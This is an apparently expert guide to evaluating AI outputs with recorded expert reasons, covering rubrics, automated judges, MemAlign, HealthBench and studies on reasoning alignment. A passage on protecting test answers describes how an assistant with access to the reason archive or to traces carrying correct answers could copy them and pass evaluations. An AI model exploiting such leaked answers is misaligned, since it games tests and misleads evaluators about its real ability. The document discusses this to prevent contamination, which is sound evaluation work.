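Better search can't recover information that nobody recorded. A model asked why the expert accepted raw tables may give a plausible reason that she never gave. Evaluators should therefore require the model to quote her words and cite the record's number, and to return nothing if it finds no relevant record. They can also repeat Karsenty's test on their own archive: collect the next 50 questions that colleagues bring to it and count how many they can answer from the experts' own words. The unanswered questions will suggest which fields to add.

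Even with a language model, the expert still does the writing and someone else gets most of the benefit, which is Grudin's problem. Evaluators can pay experts for this work, whereas designers often had to fit it around their main task, but payment doesn't guarantee careful reasons. Buckingham Shum and colleagues conclude that recording a reason has to be useful immediately as well as later. After the expert records a new verdict, an evaluator could show her how she judged similar cases, so that she can catch her own inconsistencies. The evaluator should also search the archive before asking her anything, because having to explain cancelled orders over and over will discourage her.

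### Summaries, contradictions and retired reasons

Evaluators should keep the expert's original words beside any summary. Suppose someone shortens reason A to "missing status filter", leaving out that it was about revenue, and a colleague later turns this into the rule "always filter by order status". An automated judge with that rule will fail a correct query that counts all the orders customers placed.

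Each general rule should also list the records it came from. Ten records from ten experts support a rule better than ten from one expert, and a reader can't tell the difference from the rule alone. In Compendium, the tool that Buckingham Shum and colleagues developed for recording arguments, the same note can appear in several diagrams, and a correction to it shows up in all of them. Corrections to reasons would likewise show up in a rule that links to them instead of copying them. Databricks' sample code tags a newly adjusted judge with the date and the number of cases it learned from, but doesn't list the cases. If an expert later withdraws a reason, those tags won't show whether the judge learned from it.

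Checking every pair of 500 reasons for contradictions would take 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750 comparisons. If the reasons divide evenly among 20 criteria, comparing them only within each criterion takes 20 × 300 = 6,000. A language model can make these comparisons and flag any two reasons that would lead to opposite verdicts on the same output. Comparing only within criteria will miss conflicts between reasons filed under different ones, so a random sample of the other pairs is worth checking too.

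A person should then review what the model has flagged. Two reasons may seem to conflict only because they apply to different kinds of request or come from different versions of the guidelines. But if experts disagree over whether to convert currencies at all, the conflict is real, and the company has to decide whether it wants them converted. Until it does, evaluators should keep both reasons and mark the criterion as disputed. Software can hide such disagreements. For example, when Databricks' sample code tests a judge, it uses only the first human verdict it finds for each case.

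Policies also change, so the record should state the period to which a reason applies. Suppose version 5 of the revenue guide counts non-refundable deposits on cancelled orders as revenue from 1 January 2027. An evaluator can search for every reason that relies on version 4 and mentions cancelled orders. Reason A is then incomplete for requests about 2027 but still correct for Q4 2024. MLflow has a field that marks a judgment as valid or not, and another that identifies the earlier judgment a new one overrides. Neither can hold the period, so it has to go in the metadata.

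Retiring a reason is usually better than deleting it, because someone may later need to explain an old pass rate that depended on it. The evaluator may have to delete a record if it contains a customer's data or the expert withdraws her consent. The evaluator then has to follow the links to every summary, rule and judge's prompt that quotes the reason. If developers have trained a model on the reason, deleting the record won't remove its influence on the model, and they may have to retrain it.

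### Protecting experts and test answers

Databricks' sample code identifies human reviewers by their e-mail addresses. An ID such as E07 is safer and still shows which reasons came from the same person. The evaluator can keep the list of names in a separate file that only people who need to contact experts can open. But an ID doesn't hide who the expert is if the role is "Norwegian-speaking pension lawyer" and the company has only one. Before publishing a dataset, evaluators should make roles less specific, remove exact times and look for identifying remarks in the reasons, such as "as I told the board in March". Protecting experts' identities may also improve the reasons, since an expert who expects her manager to read them may not want to write that the company's own template causes the error.

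The record for the revenue query is nearly an answer key. If the assistant can search the company's documents and the archive is among them, it can copy both repairs and pass. Putting the reasons into the assistant's prompt or training it on them may be a good way to improve it, but developers can then no longer use the same request to test it. Evaluators should therefore set aside the test items before anyone uses the reasons. All the records for an item and its near copies, such as the same request for Q3, should stay on the same side of the split.

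Databricks' *Collect feedback and build datasets* describes how reviewers can store the correct answer on the trace, beside the inputs and outputs. This is convenient, but anyone who passes the whole trace to the system under test also gives it the answer. The system should receive only the request and whatever material a real user would provide.

The company presumably wants its assistant to know how finance defines revenue, and can put the definition in the assistant's instructions. But evaluators need to hide the reasons for particular test items from the assistant. To check whether it can apply the definition or has just copied old repairs, they can ask how many orders customers placed in Q4 2024. An assistant that has only learned to filter out cancelled orders will get this wrong.

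## How to turn stored reasons into rubrics and written guidelines

Few people will read 500 stored reasons before judging a query, and many of the reasons repeat one another. Evaluators can condense them into a rubric in five steps:

1. Group the reasons that concern the same kind of fault.
2. Name each group.
3. Write a criterion for each group, with one case that passes and one that fails.
4. Apply the criteria to held-out outputs and compare the results with the expert's verdicts.
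5. Revise the criteria that led to wrong verdicts, then test again on fresh outputs.

The same steps produce a codebook if the aim is to sort faults.

### From ten reasons to three criteria

Suppose an expert has explained her verdicts on ten queries:

| Query | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fail | "Counts cancelled orders, which finance doesn't book as revenue." |
| 2 | Fail | "Our own staff's test orders are in the revenue total." |
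| 3 | Fail | "Adds euros to dollars." |
| 4 | Fail | "Stops at the first moment of December 31, so it loses a day." |
| 5 | Pass | "Includes cancelled orders, but the user asked how many orders customers placed." |
| 6 | Fail | "Converts yen at today's rate, not the rate on the day of the order." |
| 7 | Fail | "No status filter." |
| 8 | Fail | "The user meant the financial quarter. This is the calendar quarter." |
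| 9 | Pass | "Doesn't convert anything, but gives each currency its own row." |
| 10 | Fail | "Right figures, but it locked the orders table for 40 minutes." |

Two reasons belong together if one instruction to a colleague would cover both. This test groups reasons 1, 2, 5 and 7 as being about which orders to count, 3, 6 and 9 about currencies, and 4 and 8 about dates. Reason 7 is too short to classify without context, so the evaluator opens the stored record and finds that the user had asked for revenue.

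The names should be narrow. "Filter problems" would take in the date faults as well, because a query also selects dates with a filter. "Wrong orders", "mixed currencies" and "wrong dates" keep the groups apart. The evaluator can then write the criteria:

| Criterion | Passing case | Failing case |
|---|---|---|
| The query counts the orders that the request calls for and no others. Revenue excludes cancelled and test orders. | A count of orders placed that includes cancelled ones (5) | Revenue that includes cancelled orders (1) |
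| The query never adds amounts in different currencies unless it first converts them at the rate on the day of the order. | A separate row for each currency (9) | Euros added to dollars (3) |
| The query covers the whole of the period that the user meant and nothing outside it. | Query 4 with its end moved to the last moment of December 31 | Query 4 as the assistant wrote it |

Reasons for passes are as useful here as reasons for fails. The evaluator might have written "excludes cancelled and test orders" from reasons 1, 2 and 7 alone, which would wrongly fail query 5. Both reasons about dates came from fails, so she had to create a passing example by repairing query 4.

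Reason 10 fits none of the three criteria. The evaluator shouldn't stretch a criterion to include it, and she shouldn't drop it because it is the only one of its kind, since a locked orders table could stop the company from taking orders. She can ask whether the expert would fail every query that locks the table. If so, one case is enough to justify a new criterion, or an automatic time limit, since a reader may not be able to tell from a query's text how long it will run. If the expert isn't sure, the evaluator puts the reason on a list that she rereads whenever new reasons arrive.

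### Testing the criteria on held-out verdicts

Suppose a query fails the rubric if it fails any criterion, and the evaluator applies the rubric to 40 held-out queries. The expert failed 16 of them. Under the rubric, 14 fail, including 12 of the expert's 16, so the rubric's recall on fails is 75% (12 of 16) and its precision is 86% (12 of 14).

The expert's reasons show what to change. For three of the four bad queries that the rubric passed, she wrote that a join had counted some orders twice, so the criterion on orders should add "each of them once". The fourth was another slow query, which strengthens the case for a time limit. The two queries that the rubric wrongly failed covered only part of a quarter, but the users had asked for "the quarter so far", so the criterion on dates should include this as a second passing case.

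The evaluator should also read the expert's reasons for the 12 fails that the rubric got right. If the rubric failed a query for its dates and the expert failed it for double counting, the verdicts matched by chance. Once she has revised the criteria, she needs a new held-out set, preferably a larger one. With only 16 fails, a measured recall of 75% is consistent with a true rate from about 50% to 90%.

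### Letting a model do the grouping

*AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2025) automated these steps for agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many actions. One language model splits each human comment into separate points and links each point to the behavior it concerns. Another groups the points and defines each group, with examples of good and bad behavior. The researchers first tried a standard statistical method of grouping texts by similarity, but it mostly sorted the points by task. With database queries, that method would put every point about revenue requests in one group, whatever the fault.

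To decide how many criteria to keep, the researchers used two measures. *Coverage* is the share of points in the human comments that match one of the automated judge's verdicts on the criteria. *Redundancy* is the share of the judge's verdicts that match no point in the comments. Adding criteria increased redundancy, while coverage levelled off at 6 to 10 criteria, depending on the dataset. The best coverage ranged from 60% for simulated social conversations to 88% for web tasks, and it was less than 5% lower on held-out comments. When they removed the good and bad examples from the definitions, coverage fell by up to 30%, which supports giving every criterion a passing and a failing case.

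Experts don't mention everything that is wrong, so high redundancy isn't always a fault in the rubric. Someone should check a sample of the unmatched verdicts before deleting the criterion that produced them.

A criterion can also be sound but too hard for an automated judge to apply. Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues (2025), in *From Feedback to Checklists*, tested for this when they turned clinicians' comments on about 22,000 AI-written medical notes into a checklist. For each candidate question, they took ten notes that satisfied it and had a model rewrite each one to fail it. They dropped the question if the judge caught fewer than 70% of the rewritten notes. An evaluator can run the same test by removing the order-status filter from ten sound revenue queries and counting how many the judge catches.

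Zhou and colleagues compared their final 25 questions, built from clinicians' comments, with 10 that a model had written without seeing any comments. The longer list touched on 98.8% of the comments and the shorter one 97.8%, so the model identified nearly all the topics without them. But when the researchers scored 109 pairs of notes that experts had compared, only the list built from comments gave the preferred notes significantly higher scores. Its length may explain part of this, since 25 questions can separate two similar notes more finely than 10.

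### Criteria drift

An expert's criteria can also change while she is judging. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues coined the term *criteria drift* for this in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They explain that people need criteria to judge outputs, but work out those criteria by judging outputs. A rubric written beforehand is therefore incomplete.

In one study, nine software practitioners built automatic checks for a model that had to list up to three well-known people or other entities in each of 100 tweets. Five of them wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for example, had required every listed entity to be a proper noun, but after reading more outputs they wanted to require this only of most entities.

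Another criterion banned hashtags. One participant took this to mean that if a tweet said "#Nike", the model shouldn't list Nike at all. Another accepted "Nike" as long as the # sign was gone. The tool gave both the same check, a search for the # character, which matched only the second participant's verdicts. A few words of explanation from each participant would have revealed the difference.

Drift also affects the labels. One participant twice mentioned giving a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to be consistent with earlier grades. A dataset of only labels would record those grades as ordinary fails.

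The change from "every" to "most" may have corrected a needlessly strict criterion, or the participants may have lowered their standard to what this model could do. If they lowered it, a better model would get no credit for meeting the original standard. Evaluators should therefore record a reason for each change to a criterion, as experts do for verdicts. They should also settle on one version before comparing systems, and rejudge the old outputs whenever they change it.

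Shankar and colleagues doubt that people's criteria would have settled with more time, because the criteria depended on the outputs people happened to see. The study can't confirm this, since participants had at most 40 minutes and most had not chosen their task. Experts who check queries against a written definition of revenue probably change their criteria less.

### HealthBench and criteria that stay fixed

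HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests how well models answer health questions, using the same criteria for every model. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models, 262 physicians wrote separate rubrics for HealthBench's conversations, containing 48,562 different criteria. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion adds or subtracts points and that a grader marks it as met or not met. A subset of the benchmark also uses 34 consensus criteria, which several physicians validated and which apply across conversations.

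Criteria written for a single conversation improve on a general rubric because they can be very specific and they give every model the same test. But an answer loses no points for a fault that the physicians didn't foresee. Researchers also apply the criteria to new kinds of output. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used them to grade 3,474 of the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. The median summary had 12 criteria, but some had only 2, and 14 had none on accuracy or completeness. About 70% of the criteria described something that a good answer should include, so many errors that a summary might add would not lower its score.

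*GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival benchmark, criticizes HealthBench because its physicians wrote and weighted the criteria without a clear rationale for their priorities. Without one, a later user who suspects that a criterion is out of date can't tell which evidence it rested on.

Better wording of criteria may do little to make physicians agree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 verdicts on the consensus criteria and found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Differences between criteria explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether they disagreed, depending on the statistical model. If a few badly worded criteria had caused most of the disputes, that share would be much larger. All the criteria could still be equally vague, which this analysis wouldn't detect.

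Features of the conversations were somewhat more clearly related to disagreement. The odds of a dispute were about two and a half times as high when information was missing or the phrasing was ambiguous, while genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. Even missing information explained only about 3% of the variation, so most of the disagreement remains unexplained.

### Clarifying a rubric without human evidence

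If a rubric needs revising, the cheapest approach is to let models do it, using disagreements between automated judges to find the unclear wording. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this without using any human labels to choose or make the changes:

1. A model splits the rubric into clauses.
2. Five judges from three companies apply each clause to a set of sample outputs and give short reasons.
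3. For each part of the rubric, the researchers select the clauses on which the judges disagree most, up to five and never more than half of them.
4. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrites each selected clause after seeing the disputed outputs and the judges' reasons. If the judges all passed some outputs on that clause and all failed others, it also gets up to two pairs of these as examples.

The researchers then tested the new rubrics on other outputs from three datasets: SummEval (summaries of news articles), HealthBench and USR (conversations). They measured agreement among the judges with Krippendorff's alpha. They used a different measure of agreement with people for each dataset, so those figures can't be compared between rows.

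| Dataset | Change in agreement among judges | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 | −0.007 |
| HealthBench | −0.012 | −0.023 |
| USR | +0.027 | +0.005 |

Han and Kim decided beforehand to count a change in agreement among judges only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% interval excluded zero. Only the change on SummEval met this standard. They also rewrote an equal number of clauses chosen at random from those they hadn't selected. On SummEval, agreement was 0.074 higher after rewriting the disputed clauses than after rewriting the random ones, so disagreement did show where a rewrite would bring the judges together.

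It didn't bring them closer to people. None of the changes in the last column was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for nine comparisons. On all three datasets, agreement with people was slightly lower after rewriting the disputed clauses than after rewriting the random ones, although these differences could be due to chance.

This is probably because the editor could not know which reading was right. Suppose five judges apply the criterion "reports revenue in one currency" to a query that gives each currency its own row. Three fail it, and two pass it because no row mixes currencies. An editor could reword the criterion to fit either reading, and the judges would then agree, but only someone at the company can say which reading is correct. Similarly, in the tutoring study by He and colleagues, accuracy barely changed when a model rewrote the codebook without expert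 help.

A small benefit is still possible. The 95% interval for SummEval runs from −0.037 to +0.021, and the HealthBench edits affected only 15% of the test items. The editor also rewrote each clause only once.

One HealthBench criterion passes an answer only if it doesn't ask the user for more information. In a preliminary check, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged an answer made up entirely of requests for more information. It correctly explained that the answer should fail, then marked the criterion as met. Any evaluator can avoid this fault, and Zhou and colleagues reduced the risk by wording every question so that "yes" means the note is good.

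### Inferring reasons from labels

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Judge's Eyes*, tried to fill in the reasons missing from label-only datasets with *thinking traces*, the step-by-step reasoning that some language models write before they answer. Their method has four steps:

1. A model reads the original guidelines and an output, such as a short story, and rates it 16 times, writing out its reasoning each time.
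2. The researchers keep the first trace that ends in the rating people gave, and discard the rest.
3. From ten kept traces for each rating level, a model summarizes the common pattern of reasoning as step-by-step instructions.
4. From 50 kept traces for each level, a model extracts short criticisms, such as a lack of coherent plot. Software groups these and picks the most typical, and a model uses them to write a fuller description of each level.

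They did this for eight rating tasks, using traces from DeepSeek-R1 and, separately, from gpt-oss-120b. Four other models then rated held-out outputs with the old and new guidelines. The researchers measured agreement with people by *Kendall's tau*, which is 1 if two sets of ratings order every pair of items the same way and −1 if they order every pair the opposite way.

| Guidelines | Average tau | Tasks with a significant gain in tau |
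|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.316 | – |
| Rewritten with DeepSeek-R1 traces | 0.361 | 3 of 8 |
| Rewritten with gpt-oss-120b traces | 0.341 | 3 of 8 |

If ties are ignored, the larger gain means that models and people put about 68% of pairs in the same order, up from about 66%. Each significance test compared the four models' results before and after the rewrite, using a 5% threshold. If the new guidelines had no effect, fewer than one of the eight tests should come out significant, so three is more than chance would usually produce. But the tests treat the four models as the sample, so they are better at showing whether a gain is consistent across models than whether it would hold for new stories or essays.

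The results for one task also support Han and Kim's distinction between the two kinds of agreement. When models rated how engaging a story was, the DeepSeek guidelines reduced agreement among the models from 0.883 to 0.810, while average agreement with people rose from 0.303 to 0.380. That rise wasn't statistically significant, but an evaluator who looked only at agreement among the models would have rejected these guidelines.

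### Why a matching label doesn't mean matching reasons

The researchers note that a trace with the right rating is more likely to resemble human reasoning but isn't guaranteed to. The filter is weak, because a model that chose one of five ratings at random would have about a 97% chance (1 − (4/5)¹⁶) of matching the human rating at least once in 16 attempts. If the only ratings were pass and fail, a match would be almost certain. Real models don't guess at random, but some of their matches will still be due to chance.

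For example, an expert fails the revenue query because it counts cancelled orders. A model might fail it for reading raw tables, which the expert would accept. The method keeps the model's trace because its label matches the expert's, and judges following the new guidelines might then fail every query that reads raw tables.

The filter also removes some of the most informative cases. It drops an item if none of the 16 attempts reaches the human rating, and such items are likely to depend on information that people have and the model lacks, such as a company's own definition of revenue. In several of the datasets, the human rating also combined scores from multiple people, who may each have had a different reason.

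Zhang and colleagues also trained a small model on the traces, which raised its average tau from 0.197 to 0.281. Training it on ratings alone left tau at 0.191. The researchers suggest that the model trained on ratings did worse because it had stopped reasoning before it answered, so the gap may not mean that the traces captured human reasoning.

The main comparisons also don't include guidelines built from unfiltered traces, so it isn't clear how much of the effect came from the human labels and how much came from longer, more explicit guidelines. The researchers suggest that future work could improve the method by having the human rater choose the trace that best matches her own reasoning.

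### Treating a wrong reason as an error

Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, used reasons that people had written. At Netflix, a language model writes short messages that tell viewers why they might like a title, and an automated judge checks each message before anyone sees it. The researchers had about 900 messages with human verdicts, and every fail came with a reason. Their method, *Reasoning-Aligned Rubric Tuning*, revises the rubric for one criterion at a time:

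1. The judge applies the current rubric to a set of training messages and gives a verdict and a reason for each.
2. The researchers' software collects the messages on which the judge's verdict differs from the human one.
3. Where both verdicts are "fail", a second model, the *meta-judge*, compares the two reasons. If they don't match, the message counts as an error too.
4. A third model reads all these errors and rewrites the rubric.
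5. The loop repeats until the rubric does well enough or reaches a set number of rounds. The researchers keep the version that scored best on a separate set of messages.

The score in the last step is

3 × specificity + recall + reasoning agreement

Here, *specificity* is the share of the messages people failed that the judge also fails, and *recall* is the share of the messages people passed that the judge also passes. *Reasoning agreement* is the share of the messages people failed that the judge fails for the same reason. Suppose people failed 100 messages, and the judge fails 80 of them, 60 for the same reason people gave. Its specificity is 0.8 and its reasoning agreement is 0.6. Specificity has the most weight because viewers will see any bad message the judge passes.

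In this system, a wrong reason can lead the writing model to fix the wrong problem. When the judge fails a message, the writing model receives the judge's reason and tries again, up to three times. If the judge gives tone as the reason when the real fault is a false claim about the plot, the next draft may improve the tone but repeat the false claim.

To find out what the reasons added, the researchers also ran the loop without step 3, so that only wrong verdicts counted as errors. They compared the two versions on three criteria, with eight runs for each:

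| Criterion | With the check on reasons | With wrong verdicts only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Larger gain in specificity, but lower recall | Smaller gain in specificity |
| 2 | Little change, as the original rubric was already near its ceiling | No distinguishable difference |
| 3 | Higher specificity and reasoning agreement, slightly higher recall | Essentially no gain, because every rewrite made the rubric much worse |

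This is the best evidence here that human reasons add something to labels, but the check on reasons also gave the rewriting model more examples, all of them messages that deserved to fail. Those extra examples alone might have kept it from making the rubric too lenient. A fairer comparison would add the same number of correctly failed messages chosen at random.

The eight runs also reshuffled the same messages, so they aren't independent tests. Netflix keeps the criteria confidential, which makes it hard to judge where else the result would apply. The meta-judge seems reliable, since it agreed with trained raters on 98.6% of 300 pairs of reasons. But the method checks reasons only for fails, so it won't detect when the judge correctly passes a message for the wrong reasons.

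Netflix also had people review about 300 messages a week during a five-week trial. The judge's agreement with them stayed within the accepted range, but the reviewers found faults that the rubric missed. Some messages compared two stand-up specials that shared descriptive tags but belonged to very different cultural settings. Others met every required criterion but were confusing. When such a pattern recurs, Netflix's writing experts revise the guidelines, which then apply to both the human raters and the judge.

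### Are human reasons necessary?

Zhang and colleagues improved guidelines on average without any human reasons, so reasons aren't strictly necessary. But some human evidence is probably needed, since Han and Kim used none and found no detectable gain in agreement with people. Kong and colleagues' results suggest that using reasons along with labels helps more than using labels alone when the rubric still has room to improve.

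These conclusions are tentative because the studies used different tasks and measures. SummEval was the only dataset that both Zhang and colleagues and Han and Kim used, and rewritten guidelines did not significantly improve agreement with people on it in either study. Labels may have helped Zhang and colleagues less than the contrast between the two studies suggests, and some of their other tasks may just have been easier to improve.

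Whether inferred reasons are good enough probably depends on what the expert knows. A language model's training data includes a lot of writing about what makes a story complex, so the model may reconstruct a typical reader's reasons fairly well. But it can't reconstruct a finance department's unpublished rule about deposits on cancelled orders, no matter how many traces it generates.

None of the three studies compared human reasons with inferred ones on the same outputs. An evaluator with a few hundred expert verdicts and their recorded reasons could do this. She would have a model infer reasons from the labels without seeing the expert's, then build one rubric from the expert's reasons and another from the model's. Grading the same held-out outputs with both rubrics would show whether each produces the expert's verdicts and whether outputs fail for the reasons the expert gave.

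## How to give stored reasons to an automated judge

A rubric leaves out most of what the experts wrote. For example, the rule "revenue excludes cancelled orders" omits the query it came from and the expert's remark that she would accept raw tables if the total were right. Evaluators can give an automated judge more of this information by putting cases with the experts' explanations in its prompt, by automatically retrieving the relevant cases for each new output, or by training it on the reasons.

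### Explained cases in the prompt

The simplest method is to copy a few stored records into the judge's instructions. An entry for the revenue query would list the request, the query, the expert's two reasons, what would have reversed her verdict, and then the verdict. The reasons should come before the verdict because a language model tends to copy the format of its examples. If the examples put the verdict first, the judge will give its verdict and then write a reason to fit it.

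The most useful cases come in pairs that look alike but have different verdicts, such as the revenue query and the count of orders placed, because each pair shows the judge where the rule stops applying.

In a study of human rights cases, Namazov and colleagues asked three language models whether extracted passages were sufficient to support the Court's finding, and included a legal expert's explanations of other examples in the prompt. Almost every version reached a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4 with the expert, including those with Gemma, which had done very badly with a simpler prompt. But there were only 30 documents, and the researchers considered the confidence intervals too wide to rely on these figures. They tested only the expert's brief comments and a polished version of them, so we don't know whether examples with labels alone would have worked as well.

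Space in the judge's prompt is the main limit. At 200 words each, 500 records come to 100,000 words, which the judge would have to process for every output. A fixed selection of ten comes to only 2,000 words, but most of the ten will be irrelevant to any particular output.

### How MemAlign retrieves principles and cases

MemAlign, the Databricks tool from which the revenue query comes, selects cases separately for each output. Databricks describes a process with these steps:

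1. An expert reviews a batch of outputs and comments on them.
2. A language model extracts general principles from the comments, such as "Evaluate safety based on intent, not just language." The software keeps these in what Databricks calls *semantic memory*.
3. The software also stores individual cases, especially difficult ones that the judge got wrong, in *episodic memory*.
4. When a new output arrives, the software puts all the principles into the judge's prompt, along with the stored cases most similar to the new one.
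5. The judge reads the principles, the cases and the new output, and gives a verdict.

The software retrieves five cases by default, according to MLflow's guide *MemAlign Optimizer (Experimental)*. It finds them with *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts have similar numbers. But similar texts don't always have similar faults. For "revenue by segment for Q1 2025", the search should easily find the Q4 case. For "refunds by region", the most useful case might be about a currency error in a payroll query, which the search could miss because the text is so different. The principles partly make up for this because the judge receives all of them every time.

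None of this changes the underlying model, so a team can print the instructions to see what the judge has learned. If a record is withdrawn, the team can also remove what the judge learned from it. MemAlign is now MLflow's default method for adjusting judges, although MLflow's guide still describes it as experimental.

### Cost and accuracy

Databricks compared MemAlign with three *prompt optimizers*, programs that repeatedly rewrite a judge's prompt and keep the version that scores best on labeled examples. The tests covered five kinds of judgment: whether an answer is correct, whether it is faithful to its source, whether it is safe, which of two answers is better, and how well an answer meets a narrow criterion such as appropriate humor. Databricks used 50 examples from each dataset for training and the rest for testing. The judge was GPT-4.1-mini.

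On ten datasets of narrow criteria, MemAlign took about 40 seconds and cost about $0.03 to learn from up to 50 examples, while the optimizers took 9 to 85 minutes and cost $1 to $5. However, searching for cases adds 0.8 to 1 second to each later judgment, so if the judge handles outputs one at a time, the time saved is gone after roughly 500 to 6,300 outputs. MemAlign's speed is therefore most useful when an expert corrects the judge often and wants to see the effect immediately.

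MemAlign's accuracy on the training examples was often above 90%, while the optimizers tended to level off in the 70s or 80s. This shows little about learning, since MemAlign can retrieve the same example along with the expert's answer. On new examples, MemAlign was better than the optimizers at judging whether answers were correct and about as good on the other four kinds of judgment.

These results don't isolate the value of reasons, because the methods differ in many other ways. The optimizers can also use reasons, and MLflow's guide to one of the three, *GEPA Alignment Optimizer*, strongly recommends supplying them.

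### Labels only, reasons only, or both

Databricks tested the value of reasons more directly by giving MemAlign labels only, written feedback only, or both. With five or fewer examples, feedback worked slightly better than labels, but the gap narrowed with more examples. Databricks concludes that experts who only have time for a few examples may do better by explaining their judgments, and that labels alone could be enough otherwise. The conclusion about labels is more credible because it goes against Databricks' interest in promoting a tool built around written feedback.

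The result also fits the theory of learning from reasons, because a learner given only labels may have worked out the deciding feature after 50 cases.

The test covered only one criterion, whether a response interprets industry jargon correctly. It comes from Feedback Collection, a dataset whose scores and comments GPT-4 wrote, so the test probably involved no human reasons. A language model can easily guess what another model considers good use of jargon, but not a company's private rules. Reasons may therefore help for longer when experts apply such rules, but Databricks did not test this.

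### Judging machine-learning notebooks

Nosov, Martinović and colleagues report a second Databricks study in *Using MemAlign to Improve Evaluation of Traditional Machine Learning in Genie Code*. Genie Code is a coding agent that writes notebooks, documents that combine code with its results. Human experts scored 50 notebooks from 1 to 3 on up to nine dimensions and briefly justified each score. Nine automated judges, one for each dimension, used the same rubrics. The researchers divided the notebooks into four groups and tested MemAlign on each group after training it on the other three.

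They measured error as the average number of points between the judge's score and the experts'. They also tested a version with the principles but no stored cases.

| Dimension | Original error | Reduction with principles and cases | Reduction with principles only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | 0.680 | 0.500 | 0.420 |
| Model use | 0.562 | 0.438 | 0.294 (not significant) |
| Data imputation (filling in missing values) | 0.474 | 0.421 | None |

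With principles and cases, the error fell by 74%, 78% and 89% on these three dimensions, where the original judges had done worst. On data exploration, which had the next highest error at 0.407, MemAlign made the judge slightly but not significantly worse. The human graders disagreed with one another most on that dimension, so their comments may not have given the judge a consistent standard to learn.

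The percentages make the evidence look stronger than it is. Data imputation doesn't apply to every notebook, and if all errors were whole points, its figures fit a fall in total error from 9 points to 1 over 19 notebooks, or from 18 to 2 over 38. The researchers estimated their uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples from the results, but they seem to have drawn 100 notebooks at a time from a set of 50, which would make the confidence intervals about 30% too narrow.

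The study also didn't test a version that used labels without reasons. The original judges' scores were too high, and labels alone can correct that. If a judge gives a 3 whenever the expert gives a 2, subtracting a point fixes the error without any reasons. *SAJA* (Kola, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a more flexible correction. A language model scores each output on several dimensions, and a small statistical model learns from a few human labels how to convert those scores into the human verdict. This raised F1 from 78% to 86% on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers. Nosov and colleagues' judges might have improved as much with such a correction as they did with reasons.

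Databricks ran both studies of MemAlign, its own tool, and nobody else seems to have published a test of it. The closest independent evidence comes from Netflix, where Kong and colleagues found that reasons helped on two of three criteria, but they used the reasons to revise rubrics rather than to retrieve cases.

### Matching a judge's reasons with an expert's

Training changes the judge itself, so the judge no longer needs the stored cases in its prompt. Developers usually reward a judge only for reaching the right verdict. To reward it for the right reasons as well, they need a way to score its reasons.

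Wang and colleagues built a set of itemized reasons from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which expert annotators chose between two answers and explained their choices. They sampled 250 examples from each of four areas: general conversation, code, science and mathematics, and multilingual tasks. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points and left out vague ones. The researchers kept examples with three to seven points.

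The judge being tested lists its own reasons, and a second model scores from 0 to 1 how well each one matches each human point. Each reason can count towards only one point, so a broad statement such as "B is more accurate and better written" can't count for two. The judge's *rationale consistency* on that example is the total score for the best set of matches, divided by the number of human points. If an expert made four points and the judge matched two fully (1 each) and another partly (0.5), its consistency would be 2.5 / 4 = 0.625.

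Across 19 models, accuracy ranged only from about 76% to 82%, while average consistency ranged from about 0.2 to 0.4. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's consistency was nearly 50% lower. The choice of matching model made little difference, as two matching models gave almost the same scores. The ranking of judges was also similar on a separate set of 207 creative-writing examples with different annotators.

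### Training on verdicts and reasons

For training, Wang and colleagues score the judge's list of reasons by *average precision*, which gives more credit when the reasons that match the expert's points come early. At each matching reason, they calculate the share of the list so far that matches. They add these shares and divide by the number of points the expert made. If the expert made four points and only the judge's first and third reasons match, the score is (1/1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42. If only the fourth and fifth match, it is (1/4 + 2/5) / 4 = 0.16.

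They multiply this score by 1 if the verdict is right and by 0 if it is wrong. During training, the judge produces several answers to each question, and the training program makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. The researchers trained two models in this way and also trained each one with a reward for verdicts only. These are the accuracies on two benchmarks:

| Model and benchmark | Verdicts only | Verdicts and reasons |
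|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, RM-Bench | 83.6% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, JudgeBench | 70.0% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, RM-Bench | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, JudgeBench | 75.7% | 82.0% |

This is a strong labels-only control, since nothing else in the training differed. But a reward for reasons can take many values between 0 and 1, which may make learning easier regardless of the reasons' content. Training another judge on shuffled reasons would show how much of the gain came from that content.

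Training on verdicts alone made the judge's reasons worse. Consistency on HelpSteer3 fell from 0.251 to 0.211, whereas training on both verdicts and human reasons raised it to 0.372. Before training, about 18% of the judge's reasons praised one answer without comparing it with the other. This share rose to 62% after training on verdicts alone and fell to less than 0.1% after training on both. On the creative-writing examples, which were not in the training data, consistency fell from 0.239 to 0.168 with verdicts alone and rose only to 0.253 with both. In a new area, human reasons seem to have prevented a decline more than they brought the judge closer to the experts.

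Training on reasons alone failed because the judge gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasons. When the researchers added the two rewards, the verdict and the reasons were still inconsistent in 16.5% of cases, compared with 0.9% when they multiplied the rewards.

A chatbot trained using the judge that learned from both verdicts and reasons scored 69.1% on a test of creative writing, compared with 62.0% when trained using the judge that learned from verdicts alone. On a test of hard prompts, the gain was smaller, from 19.1% to 21.2%, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

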